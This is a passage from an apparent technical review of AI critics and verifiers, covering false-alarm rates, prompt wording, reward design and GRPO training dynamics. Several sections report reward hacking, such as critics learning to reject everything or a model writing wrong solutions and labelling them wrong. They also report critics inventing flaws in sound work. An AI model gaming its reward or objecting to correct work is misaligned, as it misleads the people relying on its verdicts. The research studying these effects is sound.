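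GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 70% to 86%. If it still missed about 2% of bugs, its false-alarm rate must have fallen from 59% to about 26%. Its d' would then have risen from 1.9 to 2.7 and its c from −1.2 to −0.7. This would be a better result than a higher threshold alone could give, because a higher threshold would also have made it miss more bugs.

Mahmud tested the two changes separately on the same three models. Putting the reason first, with no instruction to trace anything, raised accuracy by 8 points on average. Telling the models to trace the design while the verdict still came first tripled the length of their answers and lowered accuracy by about 1 point. In 15 responses under the original order, a model gave a verdict and then an explanation that supported the opposite one. Gemma 4, for instance, called a module correct, then explained that it computed XOR where the specification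 required XNOR. With the reason first, the models got all 15 right.

The order of the fields had little effect on models that already reason at length before answering, so it matters most for critics that answer immediately. These are also the cheapest to run on a large volume of work.

### Prompts that presuppose a flaw

A user who asks "What is wrong with this proof?" assumes something is. A critic that can only reply with a flaw will object to every proof, so the user learns nothing from the fact that it objected. Its comments may still be informative, since it might describe a fatal gap in one proof and a missing comma in another, but the user has to work out which objections matter.

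A prompt can avoid this by including an explicit way to answer "none". In *RepoDebug* (2025), a test of how well models debug code in large projects, the model first answers whether the code contains an error, and the instructions specify the exact reply to give if it doesn't. Models in that test still often changed code that had nothing to do with the error.

Many prompts encourage objections without requiring them. Mahmud told reviewers not to assume that code with valid syntax works correctly. Chen and colleagues told their critics that the assistant whose work they were checking was sometimes wrong. Both warnings are true and sound harmless, but every critic in each study received the same one, so the results don't show how many false alarms it caused. A cleaner experiment would give the same critic the same items with a neutral prompt, a prompt that warns of errors and a prompt that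 asserts an error. The closest evidence concerns revision. Farrag cites research by Mao and colleagues (2026) in which AI agents damaged correct work after someone told them it was faulty.

Telling a critic exactly what counts as a flaw shifts its threshold less than a designer would hope. In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models whether users' requests were unsafe and varied the definition of "unsafe". One definition was much stricter than usual and counted even a request for resources on self-harm as unsafe. Another treated all mentions of self-harm as safe and all mentions of sexual content as unsafe. On a multilingual set of requests, the judges changed about 5% of their verdicts when they should have changed more than 15%. Leaving out the usual definition made almost no difference to their accuracy, which suggests that they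 had been applying a standard learned in training.

The judges could apply the new definitions better than this result suggests. When Alloula and colleagues kept the same rules but called the two categories "1" and "2" instead of "safe" and "unsafe", the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts. The associations that "safe" and "unsafe" had from training apparently outweighed the definitions in the prompt. Words such as "bug" and "error" may have the same effect on critics, though safety judgments could be an extreme case, because developers train models to resist attempts to redefine what is safe.

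New definitions of safety changed the standard, but the verdicts moved too little. The results on code review show the opposite problem, because asking for an explanation and a fix changed the verdicts even though the standard for correct code stayed the same. The wording of a critic's instructions is therefore a poor guide to their effect, and anyone who rewrites them has to measure the change in false alarms and misses.

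### Accounts of the worker's own checks

AI systems often submit an answer with an account of how they checked it. In the restaurant study described earlier, Chen and colleagues found that a long and confident account made some critics more willing to object, though one might expect it to make them careless.

In one of the study's 19 tasks, the user wanted the best French restaurant in Nashville that was cheap and had good food and service. The critic saw four candidates, seven excerpts from customer reviews and an assistant's recommendation. The sound recommendation was Le Sel. The flawed one was Chateau West, which was too expensive, and one review complained about an $80 meal there. A critic that read the reviews could catch every error.

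The assistant's account came in four versions:

- no account at all
- a summary in four steps
- a seven-step account with a separate check of each requirement
- an eight-step account that also claimed to have re-examined one particular requirement, which in flawed recommendations was the one the restaurant failed

All the accounts came from templates and contained no new evidence. Five models judged every combination three times, with and without labels tying each review to a restaurant, and produced 4,551 usable verdicts.

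Without the labels, the pooled false-alarm rate rose from 39% to 60%, and about half of that rise came with the four-step summary alone. In 98% of their hits, the critics named the requirement that the restaurant had actually failed.

The pooled rates hide large differences between models:

| Critic | No account, no labels | Longest account, no labels | Longest account, with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
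| Qwen3-next-80B | 58% | 96% | 65% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 53% | 75% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% | 58% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26% | 37% | not reported here |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22% | 30% | not reported here |

The table omits the last figure for the two Claude models because, with labels, their rates stayed roughly flat as the accounts grew longer. Without labels, their rates rose by 8 and 11 points, which could be due to chance in a study of this size.

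Across all the conditions, labels cut the odds of a false alarm by about two thirds. Chen and colleagues sorted the critics' stated reasons and found that about 60% of the false alarms without labels cited uncertainty about which restaurant a review described. With labels, this reason disappeared. Some of the rejections without labels were arguably reasonable, since the researchers had told the critics to verify claims against the evidence without giving them the information they needed to do so.

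Longer accounts still increased false alarms when every review had a label. Gemma's false alarm rate rose from 5% with no account to 30% with the longest, MiniMax's from 26% to 54%, and Qwen's from 25% to 65%. In about half of the remaining false alarms, the critic treated "not proven" as "wrong", rejecting a restaurant because no review confirmed that it met some requirement. A longer account contains more claims, so a critic that does this finds more of them unproven.

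Chen and colleagues argue that claims of checking, not length alone, cause the effect. Their evidence is fairly weak. False alarms stopped rising between the seven-step and eight-step accounts, but those two are almost the same length. An account padded with irrelevant text would be a better comparison.

Confidence scores were little help in identifying false alarms from Qwen, the critic most prone to them. Qwen's confidence averaged 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it rightly accepted one. Gemma's confidence was 15.7 points lower when it was wrong, so ignoring its less confident objections might remove some of its false alarms.

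The extra suspicion caught few additional errors, because the critics were already catching nearly all of them. For 1,000 recommendations, half of them flawed, Chen and colleagues put the total of misses and false alarms, weighted equally, at 202 without an account and 300 with a detailed one. The 15-to-1 break-even ratio given earlier comes from the same calculation. Accounts might be more useful when errors are hard to see, but the study can't show this, since each flawed restaurant failed exactly one requirement and a visible review always revealed the failure. The study also covers only one kind of task, and the two steadiest models come from the same company.

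By contrast, the defences that Claude Opus 4.5 read in Elasky and colleagues' study made it more lenient. One plausible reason is that those defences argued about the puzzle itself, which gave the model grounds to accept the answer, whereas the restaurant accounts only asserted that someone had checked, which added another claim to verify.

Even evidence from running the code may shift a critic less than expected. Farrag ran each program on the examples in its requirement and showed the critics the results. False alarms fell by only 1.5 percentage points, and with the corrected labels the change was too small to distinguish from zero. Farrag also let a coding agent, OpenAI's Codex, run programs while it reviewed them. It missed no bugs but rejected 18% of the correct HumanEval programs, about twice the average for the six critics without tools. In 168 of the 171 reviews in which the agent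 ran commands, it first replaced the program with its own fix and ran only that. Running the fix can show that it works, but gives no evidence that the original program was broken.

### What people do when targets become rare

A critic's precision at a low base rate is easy to calculate if its hit and false-alarm rates stay the same as flaws become rare. In people, these rates often change, and psychologists have found shifts in both directions.

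In an artificial baggage-screening task run by Wolfe and colleagues (2005), participants missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Later studies found the same effect in professionals. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* lists radiologists, airport screeners and drivers watching for hazards among those affected.

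At least part of this effect seems to come from a higher threshold. People who rarely see a target get used to answering "absent", and *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes how this habit can make them answer too soon. Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven remedies. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one helped people find rare targets, which was to insert bursts in which targets were common and people got feedback. It also increased false alarms. A lower threshold would produce both changes.

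Inattention may matter more than a shift in threshold. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, compared 60 people's searches for targets that appeared 10% or 50% of the time, and concluded that most misses of rare targets happen because attention drifts. A searcher whose attention has drifted has lost sensitivity, so lowering the threshold would be the wrong remedy.

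Levari and colleagues found the opposite shift in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018). People looked at dots ranging from purple to blue and said whether each was blue. As blue dots became rare, people began to call some purple dots blue. When threatening faces became rare, they began to see neutral faces as threatening, and when unethical research proposals became rare, they rejected innocuous ones. This happened even when the researchers warned people about the effect and paid them to resist it.

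A weapon in a suitcase is definitely a weapon, but a searcher may overlook it. In the dot task, the dots were in plain view, and the only difficulty was deciding which ones counted as blue. Feedback appears to matter even more than this difference between the tasks. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, found that as targets became rarer, people who learned after each answer whether they were right became less willing to report a target, while people without feedback became more willing.

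This makes sense if people use whatever information they have to set the threshold. When targets are rare, most doubtful items are not targets, so someone who gets feedback learns that reporting them is usually a mistake. Someone without feedback can only compare each item with the others, so once the clearly blue dots are gone, the bluest of the remaining dots looks quite blue.

### Whether rarity affects an AI critic

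An AI critic that reviews each program in a new conversation can't show either effect the way people do. It doesn't get bored, and it has no memory of how many flaws the last hundred programs contained. Its threshold stays the same, and its precision falls as calculated earlier.

The rarity of flaws can still affect the critic if it reviews many items in one conversation, if its instructions state how common flaws are, or if its developers train it further on work with few flaws. Long conversations resemble Levari's experiments if nobody tells the critic which of its objections were right. A critic that has read fifty clean programs might then start treating a clumsy variable name as a defect. This is speculation, and direct tests on AI critics seem scarce. The experiments on code, chip designs and restaurants presented each item separately and kept the share of flawed work at around half,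 so they can't show whether this happens. A direct test could place the same borderline programs at the end of two long conversations, one full of buggy programs and one with hardly any.

Levari's results are about people, so they are more likely to apply to the people who label a critic's test items than to the critic itself. If a generator improves and its serious errors disappear, labelers may gradually start to count lesser defects as flaws. The critic's measured false-alarm rate would then fall even if the critic had not changed.

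Some evidence on stated base rates comes from a task other than criticism. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked six fairly small language models whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. Each model was tested before and after post-training, the stage that turns a model that continues text into an assistant. Some prompts included the information that 20% or 80% of the texts came from an AI.

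Changing the rate in that sentence from 20% to 80% raises the prior odds from 1:4 to 4:1, a factor of 16, so an ideal judge's log-odds should rise by ln 16, or 2.77, for every text. Before post-training, the models' log-odds rose by only 0.18 to 1.40, or 6% to 51% of the right amount. After post-training, the log-odds of five of the six models rose too much, by a total of 3.67 to 10.93, or 1.3 to 3.9 times the right amount. Those of the sixth, OLMo 3 Think, still rose too little.

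To see what such errors could do to a critic, suppose one has d' = 2 and c = 0, which is the best threshold when half of the work is flawed and misses and false alarms are equally bad. The critic then reads in its instructions that only 5% of the work is flawed, which is correct. At that rate, the best c is about 1.5, as calculated earlier. The table shows what happens to 1,000 items if the critic raises c only part of the way, or too far.

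| Adjustment, compared with the ideal | c | Flaws caught (of 50) | False alarms (of 950) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.1 | 41 | 131 |
| 51% | 0.8 | 30 | 38 |
| 100% | 1.5 | 16 | 6 |
| 1.3 times | 1.9 | 9 | 2 |
| 3.9 times | 5.7 | 0 | 0 |

At one extreme the critic practically ignores the base rate, and at the other it approves everything.

The largest of these figures probably exaggerates the problem. Post-trained models gave more extreme odds in response to both the texts and the base rate. If a critic also overreacts to the evidence in an item, a strong sign of a flaw can still outweigh the stated rate. Relative to how much the models' odds varied between texts, the base rate's influence grew after post-training in five of the six model families, but by less than the raw figures suggest.

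Small changes in wording also mattered. When Laubrock named the share of human texts first instead of the share of AI texts, the shift in one post-trained model, Gemma 3 4B, fell from 10.65 to 5.61. Swapping the order of the two possible answers, which carries no information about the text, moved the criterion by 0.78 on average, more than asking for a fix moved it in most of the code reviewers.

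## How training makes a critic too ready to object

Training sets a critic's initial threshold for objecting, which prompts and context then shift. A critic trained by reinforcement learning drifts towards whatever earns the most reward, and many reward schemes give more credit for catching flaws than for leaving sound work alone. Others make critics too reluctant to object.

### CriticGPT and its inserted bugs

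An early example is CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that McAleese and colleagues trained at OpenAI in 2024. It reviewed code, mostly Python, written by ChatGPT. Each critique quoted parts of the code and commented on them.

People had to rate the critiques during training, which is hard if nobody knows what is wrong with the code. Contractors therefore first inserted a subtle bug into code ChatGPT had written, then described the bug as if they had caught it in a review. They also had to check that an existing critic missed the bug at least once in three attempts, though the researchers didn't enforce this strictly.

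The same contractors then compared three model-written critiques with their own description of the bug. They rated each critique from 1 to 7 on six questions:

- Did it mention the inserted bug?
- Did it miss any other clear and severe problem?
- Did it contain a nitpick?
- Did it contain a "fake problem"?
- Was it concise?
- How good was it overall, compared with the others?

A second model learned to predict the overall ratings, and its predictions became the critic's reward.

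Raters agreed with each other more often when bugs had been inserted, because they had something definite to look for. Critics trained only on unmodified code did much worse in automated tests. But most of the training code contained a bug, so the critic got less training in leaving correct code alone.

Longer critiques tend to do better on the first two questions, because every comment is another chance to name the bug. Suppose each comment has a 20% chance of naming it and a 15% chance of being false, independently of the other comments. A critique with five comments then has a 67% chance of naming the bug and a 56% chance of making at least one false claim. McAleese and colleagues found that the critic models that invented more bugs also caught more real ones.

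One sample critique has both kinds of comment. A user asked for a function that opens a file only if it is inside the folder `/safedir`, and ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's path started with `/safedir`. CriticGPT correctly pointed out that a folder with a similar name, such as `/safedir2`, would also pass. It also objected that the code opened files only for reading, although the user hadn't asked to write to them.

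Automatic rewards can favour length in the same way. *Sphinx* (2026) describes a reward for code review that depends on how many checklist items the review covers. Since a longer review is likely to cover more items, the reward also includes a penalty for length.

### Trading real issues against spurious ones

McAleese and colleagues controlled the length of critiques with a procedure they called Force Sampling Beam Search. It works as follows:

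1. Force the critic to begin by quoting part of the code, and generate four versions of what comes next.
2. Score the versions with the reward model and keep the best two.
3. Force the critic to add another quotation to each of these, again generating four versions.
4. Continue for four rounds in total, which produces 4 + 3 × 8 = 28 candidate critiques.
5. Choose the candidate with the highest value of

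$$\text{reward model's score} + \lambda \times \text{number of quoted passages}$$

An extra comment is worth including if it lowers the reward model's score by less than λ. A user can therefore make the critic more ready to object by raising λ, without retraining it. The researchers tried four settings, which averaged two, three, four and five quoted passages, and used the one that averaged four as their standard version. The search forces the critic to quote something, so every candidate has at least one passage to comment on, even when the code is sound.

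With this search, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those of human contractors in 63% of comparisons on naturally occurring bugs, and in more than 80% on inserted ones. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on a typical review. But CriticGPT invented bugs and nitpicked much more often than the contractors did, though less often than ChatGPT.

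Reinforcement learning alone made the critic more cautious. Without the search, CriticGPT made fewer and more accurate comments than ChatGPT, and it could be less comprehensive on naturally occurring bugs. This may be partly because it received less training than ChatGPT. Still, raters were told to favour accurate critiques without nitpicks, and a reward based on such ratings may well raise a critic's threshold for objecting.

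The researchers also tested teams, in which a contractor started from CriticGPT's comments and could delete, edit or add to them. Contractors often deleted comments and more rarely added them. The teams' critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's and had fewer invented bugs and nitpicks, though still more than those of contractors working alone. For a given level of comprehensiveness, the teams made fewer spurious claims than CriticGPT did at any setting of the search.

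None of these tests measured how often CriticGPT objects to correct code, because all the code in them had a known bug. Two side experiments are more informative. In the first, a version of CriticGPT without the search reviewed ChatGPT answers, mostly not about code, that a person had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second person agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without a critique, a second person rated only 6% of "flawless" answers similarly poorly. Still, about three quarters of the reported problems were invented, minor or unconvincing to the second person.

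In the second experiment, contractors saw a right and a wrong solution to a hard programming problem and had to pick the right one. Critiques of both solutions did not significantly help them. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic, an early version, couldn't find the bugs in the wrong solutions.

They don't know which balance between real and spurious comments would train the best generator. Finding out would require a separate round of data collection and training for each setting, which was too expensive. (OpenAI's later code reviewer, discussed with the remedies, favours accuracy over coverage.)

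### Rewarding the critic for the revised answer

CriticGPT's reward depended on people's opinions of its critiques. Xi and colleagues instead tried basing the reward on how an answer changed when the generator revised it. In preliminary experiments, they trained critics from a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on school mathematics problems with known answers.

Let r(y) be 1 if the generator's first answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let r(y′) be the same for the revised answer. The three rewards were

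$$r_{\text{refine}} = r(y'), \qquad r_{\Delta} = r(y') - r(y)$$

$$r_{\text{correction}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the first answer is wrong and the revised one is right} \\ 0.2 & \text{if both are right} \\ 0 & \text{if the revised answer is wrong} \end{cases}$$

The first two rewards made critics conservative. The generator changed fewer right answers to wrong ones but didn't get much better at correcting wrong answers. The third reward made critics aggressive. The generator corrected more wrong answers but kept making right ones wrong. Final accuracy was disappointing in both cases.

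The first two rewards differ only by r(y), which the critic can't influence because the first answer is written before the critique. Both rewards therefore favour the same critiques, so it makes sense that they had similar effects.

Xi and colleagues also tracked the critics' verdicts during training. Under each reward, the critics got better at judging one kind of answer, right or wrong, and worse at judging the other. In signal detection terms, the rewards mostly moved the threshold for calling an answer wrong.

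### The threshold that a reward implies

A calculation not in Xi and colleagues' paper shows why the third reward makes critics more aggressive. Let p be the critic's estimate of the probability that an answer is wrong. Assume that an objection fixes a wrong answer with probability s and breaks a right one with the same probability, and that silence changes nothing.

If the reward is for final correctness, silence earns 1 − p on average. An objection earns ps + (1 − p)(1 − s). The difference is

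$$ps + (1-p)(1-s) - (1-p) = s(2p - 1)$$

so objecting pays when p is above 1/2.

With 1 for a repair and 0.2 for a right answer kept, silence earns 0.2(1 − p) and an objection earns ps + 0.2(1 − p)(1 − s). The difference is now

$$s\,[\,p - 0.2(1-p)\,]$$

so objecting pays when p is above 1/6. The critic earns the most by objecting even to answers that it thinks are 80% likely to be right. This is the best policy for someone who considers a miss five times as bad as a false alarm, whether or not the designers meant to express that preference.

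The number of resulting false alarms depends on the critic's sensitivity. The table applies the formula for the best criterion from the section on signal detection theory, assuming half of the answers are wrong. The first figure in each pair is the share of wrong answers that the critic objects to, and the second is the share of right answers that it objects to.

| Sensitivity | Reward for final correctness | 1 for a repair, 0.2 for a right answer kept |
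|---|---|---|
| d' = 1 | 69% / 31% | 98% / 87% |
| d' = 2 | 84% / 16% | 96% / 42% |
| d' = 3 | 93% / 7% | 98% / 17% |

With the third reward, a weak critic does best by objecting to almost everything, while a sensitive one can afford to be selective.

In practice, objections are unlikely to repair wrong answers and break right ones at the same rate. If an objection repairs 10% of wrong answers and breaks 30% of right ones, the two thresholds rise from 1/2 and 1/6 to 3/4 and 3/8. Under the first reward, a critic working with such a generator should usually not object. This might explain why rewarding final correctness made Xi and colleagues' critics conservative, since small models often struggle to fix their mistakes.

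### Training the verdict first

Xi and colleagues' remedy, Critique-RL, trains the critic in two stages. In the first, the critic gets a reward of 1 if its verdict on the original answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, regardless of the revised answer. In the second, it gets 1 if the revised answer is right, plus 0.2 if its verdict on the original was right. The second stage also penalises the critic for moving far from the model that the first stage produced.

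Two-stage training worked better than training on revised answers alone. On a set of competition mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter generator got 45.7% right without a critic, 53.9% with a critic trained by an earlier method that used only indirect rewards, and 58.4% with the two-stage critic. The earlier critic's verdicts were right 71.4% of the time, and the two-stage critic's were right 85.2% of the time. The two-stage critic improved the generator's accuracy by an average of 9.0 percentage points across the three kinds of problem in the training data, and by 5.7 points on two kinds outside it.

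The improvement was smaller on multiple-choice algebra problems, at 2.4 points. A critic trained only to imitate example critiques lowered accuracy on those problems by 3.9 points.

The aggressive reward did little damage once the critic's verdicts were good. When Xi and colleagues used it in the second stage of training the smaller 3-billion-parameter model, final accuracy on competition mathematics fell only from 48.6% to 47.7%. Removing the second stage's safeguards for the verdict lowered accuracy to 47.3% and the share of correct verdicts from 82.8% to 77.7%. This fits the table above, in which a lopsided reward causes fewer false alarms when the critic is more sensitive.

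Similar incentives apply to the model that receives the criticism. In *ReCrit*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide whether to change their answers to science questions after a challenge. The reward was 1 for correcting a wrong answer, −1 for replacing a right answer with a wrong one, 0.6 for staying right and −0.1 for staying wrong. Under the same assumptions as before, changing an answer raises the expected reward only if the answer is at least 59% likely to be wrong.

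Rewarding only the final answer barely helped. On average across three sets of questions, the model corrected 3.9% of its answers and changed 3.7% from right to wrong. When the reward distinguished the four outcomes, the model corrected 7.5% and changed 3.3% from right to wrong. Raising the penalty for answers that stayed wrong from 0.1 to 0.4 made the model change more right answers to wrong ones, as the calculation would predict. The model also corrected fewer wrong answers, which the calculation doesn't explain.

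### Training data with too few sound examples

A critic can become too ready to object if most of its training examples are flawed, even when the reward treats false alarms and missed errors equally. In *Critique to Verify*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained a critic of mathematical solutions on data in which about 75% of the solutions were wrong, and it soon began to call almost every solution wrong. The problem disappeared when the data had equal numbers of right and wrong solutions.

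The researchers call this reward hacking, meaning that the model found a way to earn reward without doing the task. A critic that can't yet tell right from wrong earns 75% of the maximum reward by always objecting, and 50% by guessing at random. Training also pushes a better critic toward objecting, though less strongly. With d' = 2, the best criterion on this mostly flawed training data is about −0.5. The critic then rejects 33% of sound work, compared with 16% if it had trained on an even mix. That criterion is right for work that is mostly flawed, but the critic will probably keep using it on work that isn't.

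Flawed solutions can easily outnumber correct ones in a critic's training data, because models get most hard problems wrong. In *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained one model both to solve mathematics problems and to judge its own solutions. Its verdicts were 74.9% accurate when it trained on a random sample of solutions. Giving a larger reward for correct verdicts on the rarer kind of solution raised accuracy to 77.4%, and keeping one right and one wrong solution to each problem raised it to 78.6%.

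The same researchers moved the threshold on purpose. Their standard reward gave the critic 0.7 for any correct verdict. When they changed this to 0.8 for correctly rejecting a solution and 0.6 for correctly accepting one, the critic accepted fewer correct solutions, but the solutions it did accept were more likely to be correct. Swapping the two numbers had the opposite effect. By the same kind of calculation as before, objecting becomes worthwhile when the chance of a flaw exceeds 43% under the first pair of rewards and 57% under the second, so even a modest difference in reward can visibly change a critic's behaviour.

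Yang, Wang and colleagues also trained a model by rewarding only its critiques, though it still wrote the solutions it critiqued. The model ended up writing wrong solutions and labeling them all as wrong. The researchers interpret this as a deliberate shortcut. But because its solutions earned no reward, the model may just have become worse at solving problems, which would have made "wrong" the verdict most likely to be correct.

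Another of their rewards has a less obvious bias. To encourage accurate explanations, they let the model revise each solution after the critique and gave a bonus if the revised solution was right. The bonus was 0.7 if the critique had objected, but only 0.1 if it had approved. A false alarm therefore earns 0.7 if the revised solution is still right, almost as much as the 0.8 for approving a right solution. If a revision repairs half of wrong solutions and breaks half of right ones, objecting has a higher expected reward than approving whenever the chance of a flaw exceeds 30%. The bonus improved the accuracy of both solutions and verdicts, but false alarms could have increased even as overall accuracy rose.

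### A critic of university-level proofs

*ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest measurements of how training shifts the threshold. The researchers trained a 35-billion-parameter model to check university-level proofs and tested several versions of it on 94 proofs outside the training data. The table gives their results, with d' and c calculated from the two rates.

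| Training | Flawed proofs rejected | Sound proofs rejected | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 51.6% | 23.9% | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Reward for the verdict only | 67.3% | 34.5% | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Reward for the verdict and the reasons | 72.1% | 33.9% | 1.0 | −0.1 |
| The same, with more examples, mostly flawed | 79.8% | 43.2% | 1.0 | −0.3 |
| The same, with added sound proofs | 77.0% | 18.6% | 1.6 | 0.1 |

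Rewarding only the verdict made the critic more likely to object but hardly improved its sensitivity. This wasn't necessarily a bad change, because the original model was lenient. Kong and colleagues then added examples they had chosen for being difficult to judge. Most of these turned out to contain errors, and training on them raised the false alarm rate to 43%.

To restore the balance, they had models repair flawed proofs by following experts' suggestions, and kept about 1,200 repaired proofs that other strong models accepted. Adding these cut false alarms by more than half, while the critic rejected almost as many flawed proofs as before. A different threshold alone could not have done this, so the sound examples must also have taught the critic to tell the two kinds of proof apart. With only 94 test proofs, differences of a few points may be due to chance, but a fall from 43% to 19%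 is harder to dismiss. (Kong and colleagues then ran the critic eight times on each proof, a method covered with the remedies.)

General-purpose models also differ widely in how strictly they judge proofs. On a larger set of 888 proofs, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 rejected 95 sound ones, 94 of them because it was too strict. For example, it treated conventional omissions or harmless notation as serious errors. Before its special training, the 35-billion-parameter model rejected only 17 sound proofs but accepted 251 flawed ones, while GPT-5.5 accepted 112.

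Models that are better at writing proofs may also judge them more strictly. In a comparison of eleven models and model settings on 31 hard problems, the better provers caught more flawed proofs (a correlation of 0.78) and tended to accept fewer sound ones (−0.49). Claude Opus 4.8, one of the best provers, was an exception. It accepted 96% of sound proofs and caught only 47% of flawed ones.

### Right scores for invented reasons

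A critic can also learn to invent flaws without becoming any readier to reject sound work. As mentioned earlier, the first reward for DeepSeekMath-V2's proof verifier allowed this. Shao and colleagues based it on how close the verifier's score s′ was to the expert's score s:

$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

The verifier earned no more reward for finding the real error in a flawed proof than for inventing one, even though finding it is harder. But if a proof is sound and deserves a score of 1, a verifier that invents a flaw and lowers the score accordingly loses reward, so the training still discourages false verdicts on sound proofs.

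To add the meta-verification described earlier, Shao and colleagues asked mathematical experts to rate the verifier's analyses, and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict the ratings. The verifier's new reward was

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \times R_{\text{score}} \times R_{\text{meta}}$$

where the first term is 1 if the output has the required format and 0 otherwise, and the last is the meta-verifier's rating. Since the terms multiply, an analysis with a rating of 0 earns nothing, however accurate the score.

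The average rating of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores stayed as accurate as before. The true improvement may be smaller, because the same meta-verifier supplied both the ratings and the training reward. The verifier could have learned to write analyses that this model rates highly. New expert ratings would be stronger evidence.

Rewarding objections only when their reasons are true could, in principle, make a critic more reluctant to object. Suppose the critic gives only yes-or-no verdicts, believes a proof is flawed with probability p, and can identify the real error in a flawed proof with probability g. Objecting then has an expected reward of pg and approving has one of 1 − p, so objecting has the higher expected reward only when p exceeds 1/(1 + g). If g is 1/2, the threshold is 2/3 instead of 1/2. The critic would then approve some proofs it believes are probably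 wrong, because it can't reliably identify the error.

Kong and colleagues' results show no sign of this. Their critic caught slightly more flawed proofs when the reward covered its reasons as well as its verdict, and had practically the same false-alarm rate. Having to find the real error may have made it better at checking proofs.

False reasons are common enough to be worth penalising. When Kong and colleagues required critics to explain the flaw correctly as well as reject a flawed proof, the critics' average success rate fell by 12.3 percentage points. Yang, Guo and colleagues used training critiques that all reached the right verdict, but people who checked small samples found 20 to 23% inaccurate.

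### Other rewards that check the objection

Several other papers apply the same idea outside mathematics. In *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026), a critic must give a reason whenever it rejects an image, and a separate model checks whether that reason identifies a real problem. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) extends the check to models that judge answers by human values, where experts may disagree about what counts as a flaw. *EnGRICH* (2026) addresses this difficulty by extracting general criteria from human-written critiques and using them to assess a critic's reasoning on examples labeled only with a final preference.

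Some checks are too shallow to catch invented flaws. *ProofVerifier* (2026) reports that garbled reasoning could still earn a reward if it ended in the right verdict. After a model was added to cancel the reward when the text had obvious defects, training remained stable for more than 300 steps. But the added model doesn't check the mathematics, so a fluent description of an error that doesn't exist would pass.

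A reward can also judge the critique and the revision together. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) compares three rewards for critics of open-ended writing. The first rates the critique alone, for qualities such as being specific and important. The second compares only the two drafts, giving 1 if the revision is better, 0.5 if it is about as good and 0 if it is worse. The third considers whether the critique identified a real weakness, whether the writer acted on it, and whether that part of the text improved. Under the second reward, a critic could earn 1 for an invented complaint if the writer happened to improve something else. The third is meant to prevent this, though it relies on a model to judge whether a weakness is real.

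*ProCrit* (2026), which trains a critic to help a model detect sarcasm, rewards feedback only if the revised answer is verifiably better. Other feedback is neither rewarded nor penalised, which is meant to keep the critic from learning to give generic or unnecessary advice. This works when the first answer is wrong, because useless feedback then earns less than useful feedback. When the first answer is right, no feedback can improve it, so needless advice earns the same as any other response. Only a separate part of the reward, which penalises the critic for giving right answers low scores, can teach it to leave them alone.

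## What false objections do to the model being trained

When a critic supplies the reward for a generator, each false alarm trains the generator away from a correct answer. Training averages over thousands of verdicts, so scattered false alarms mostly slow it down. False alarms do more damage when they fall mainly on hard problems. A critic that always objects to the same harmless feature also changes how the generator writes.

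### From verdicts to advantages

The training method described at the start, which compares each answer's reward with the average of its group, is called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The verifier gives answer i a reward $r_i$ of 1 if it accepts the answer and 0 if it rejects it. GRPO then calculates each answer's advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

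Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

Suppose a generator writes eight answers and three are right. With an error-free verifier, each right answer has an advantage of 1.29 and each wrong answer has −0.77. If the verifier wrongly rejects one right answer, its advantage drops to −0.58, the same as a wrong answer's, while the other two right answers rise to 1.73. Training then discourages one right answer and reinforces the other two more strongly than it would have without the error.

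Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out the average effect. In the notation used here, let p be the share of the generator's answers to a problem that are flawed, H the verifier's hit rate and F its false-alarm rate. The verifier accepts a sound answer with probability 1 − F and a flawed one with probability 1 − H, so the share of all answers it accepts is

$$a = (1-p)(1-F) + p(1-H) = 1 - F - pJ$$

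where J = H − F is Youden's index. Since every reward is 0 or 1, the standard deviation of the rewards is $\sigma = \sqrt{a(1-a)}$. In a large group, the mean and standard deviation are close to a and σ, which gives the expected advantages

$$E[A \mid \text{sound}] = \frac{(1-F) - a}{\sigma}, \qquad E[A \mid \text{flawed}] = \frac{(1-H) - a}{\sigma}$$

Subtracting the second from the first removes a:

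$$E[A \mid \text{sound}] - E[A \mid \text{flawed}] = \frac{H - F}{\sigma} = \frac{J}{\sigma}$$

This gap is what pushes the generator towards sound answers.

### Learning, drift and collapse

Rad and colleagues then derive how fast the flawed share changes. With a learning rate of η, and only two kinds of answer,

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,[p(1-p)]^2$$

The factor p(1 − p) appears twice, once because GRPO learns by comparing answers and needs both sound and flawed ones, and once because a given change to the model's internal scores moves a probability most when that probability is near one half.

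Everything else on the right is positive, so the sign of J determines whether the flawed share grows or shrinks. If J is above 0, the flawed share shrinks towards zero. If J is 0, the verifier accepts sound and flawed answers equally often and the generator only drifts at random. If J is below 0, training makes flawed answers more common until the generator produces little else.

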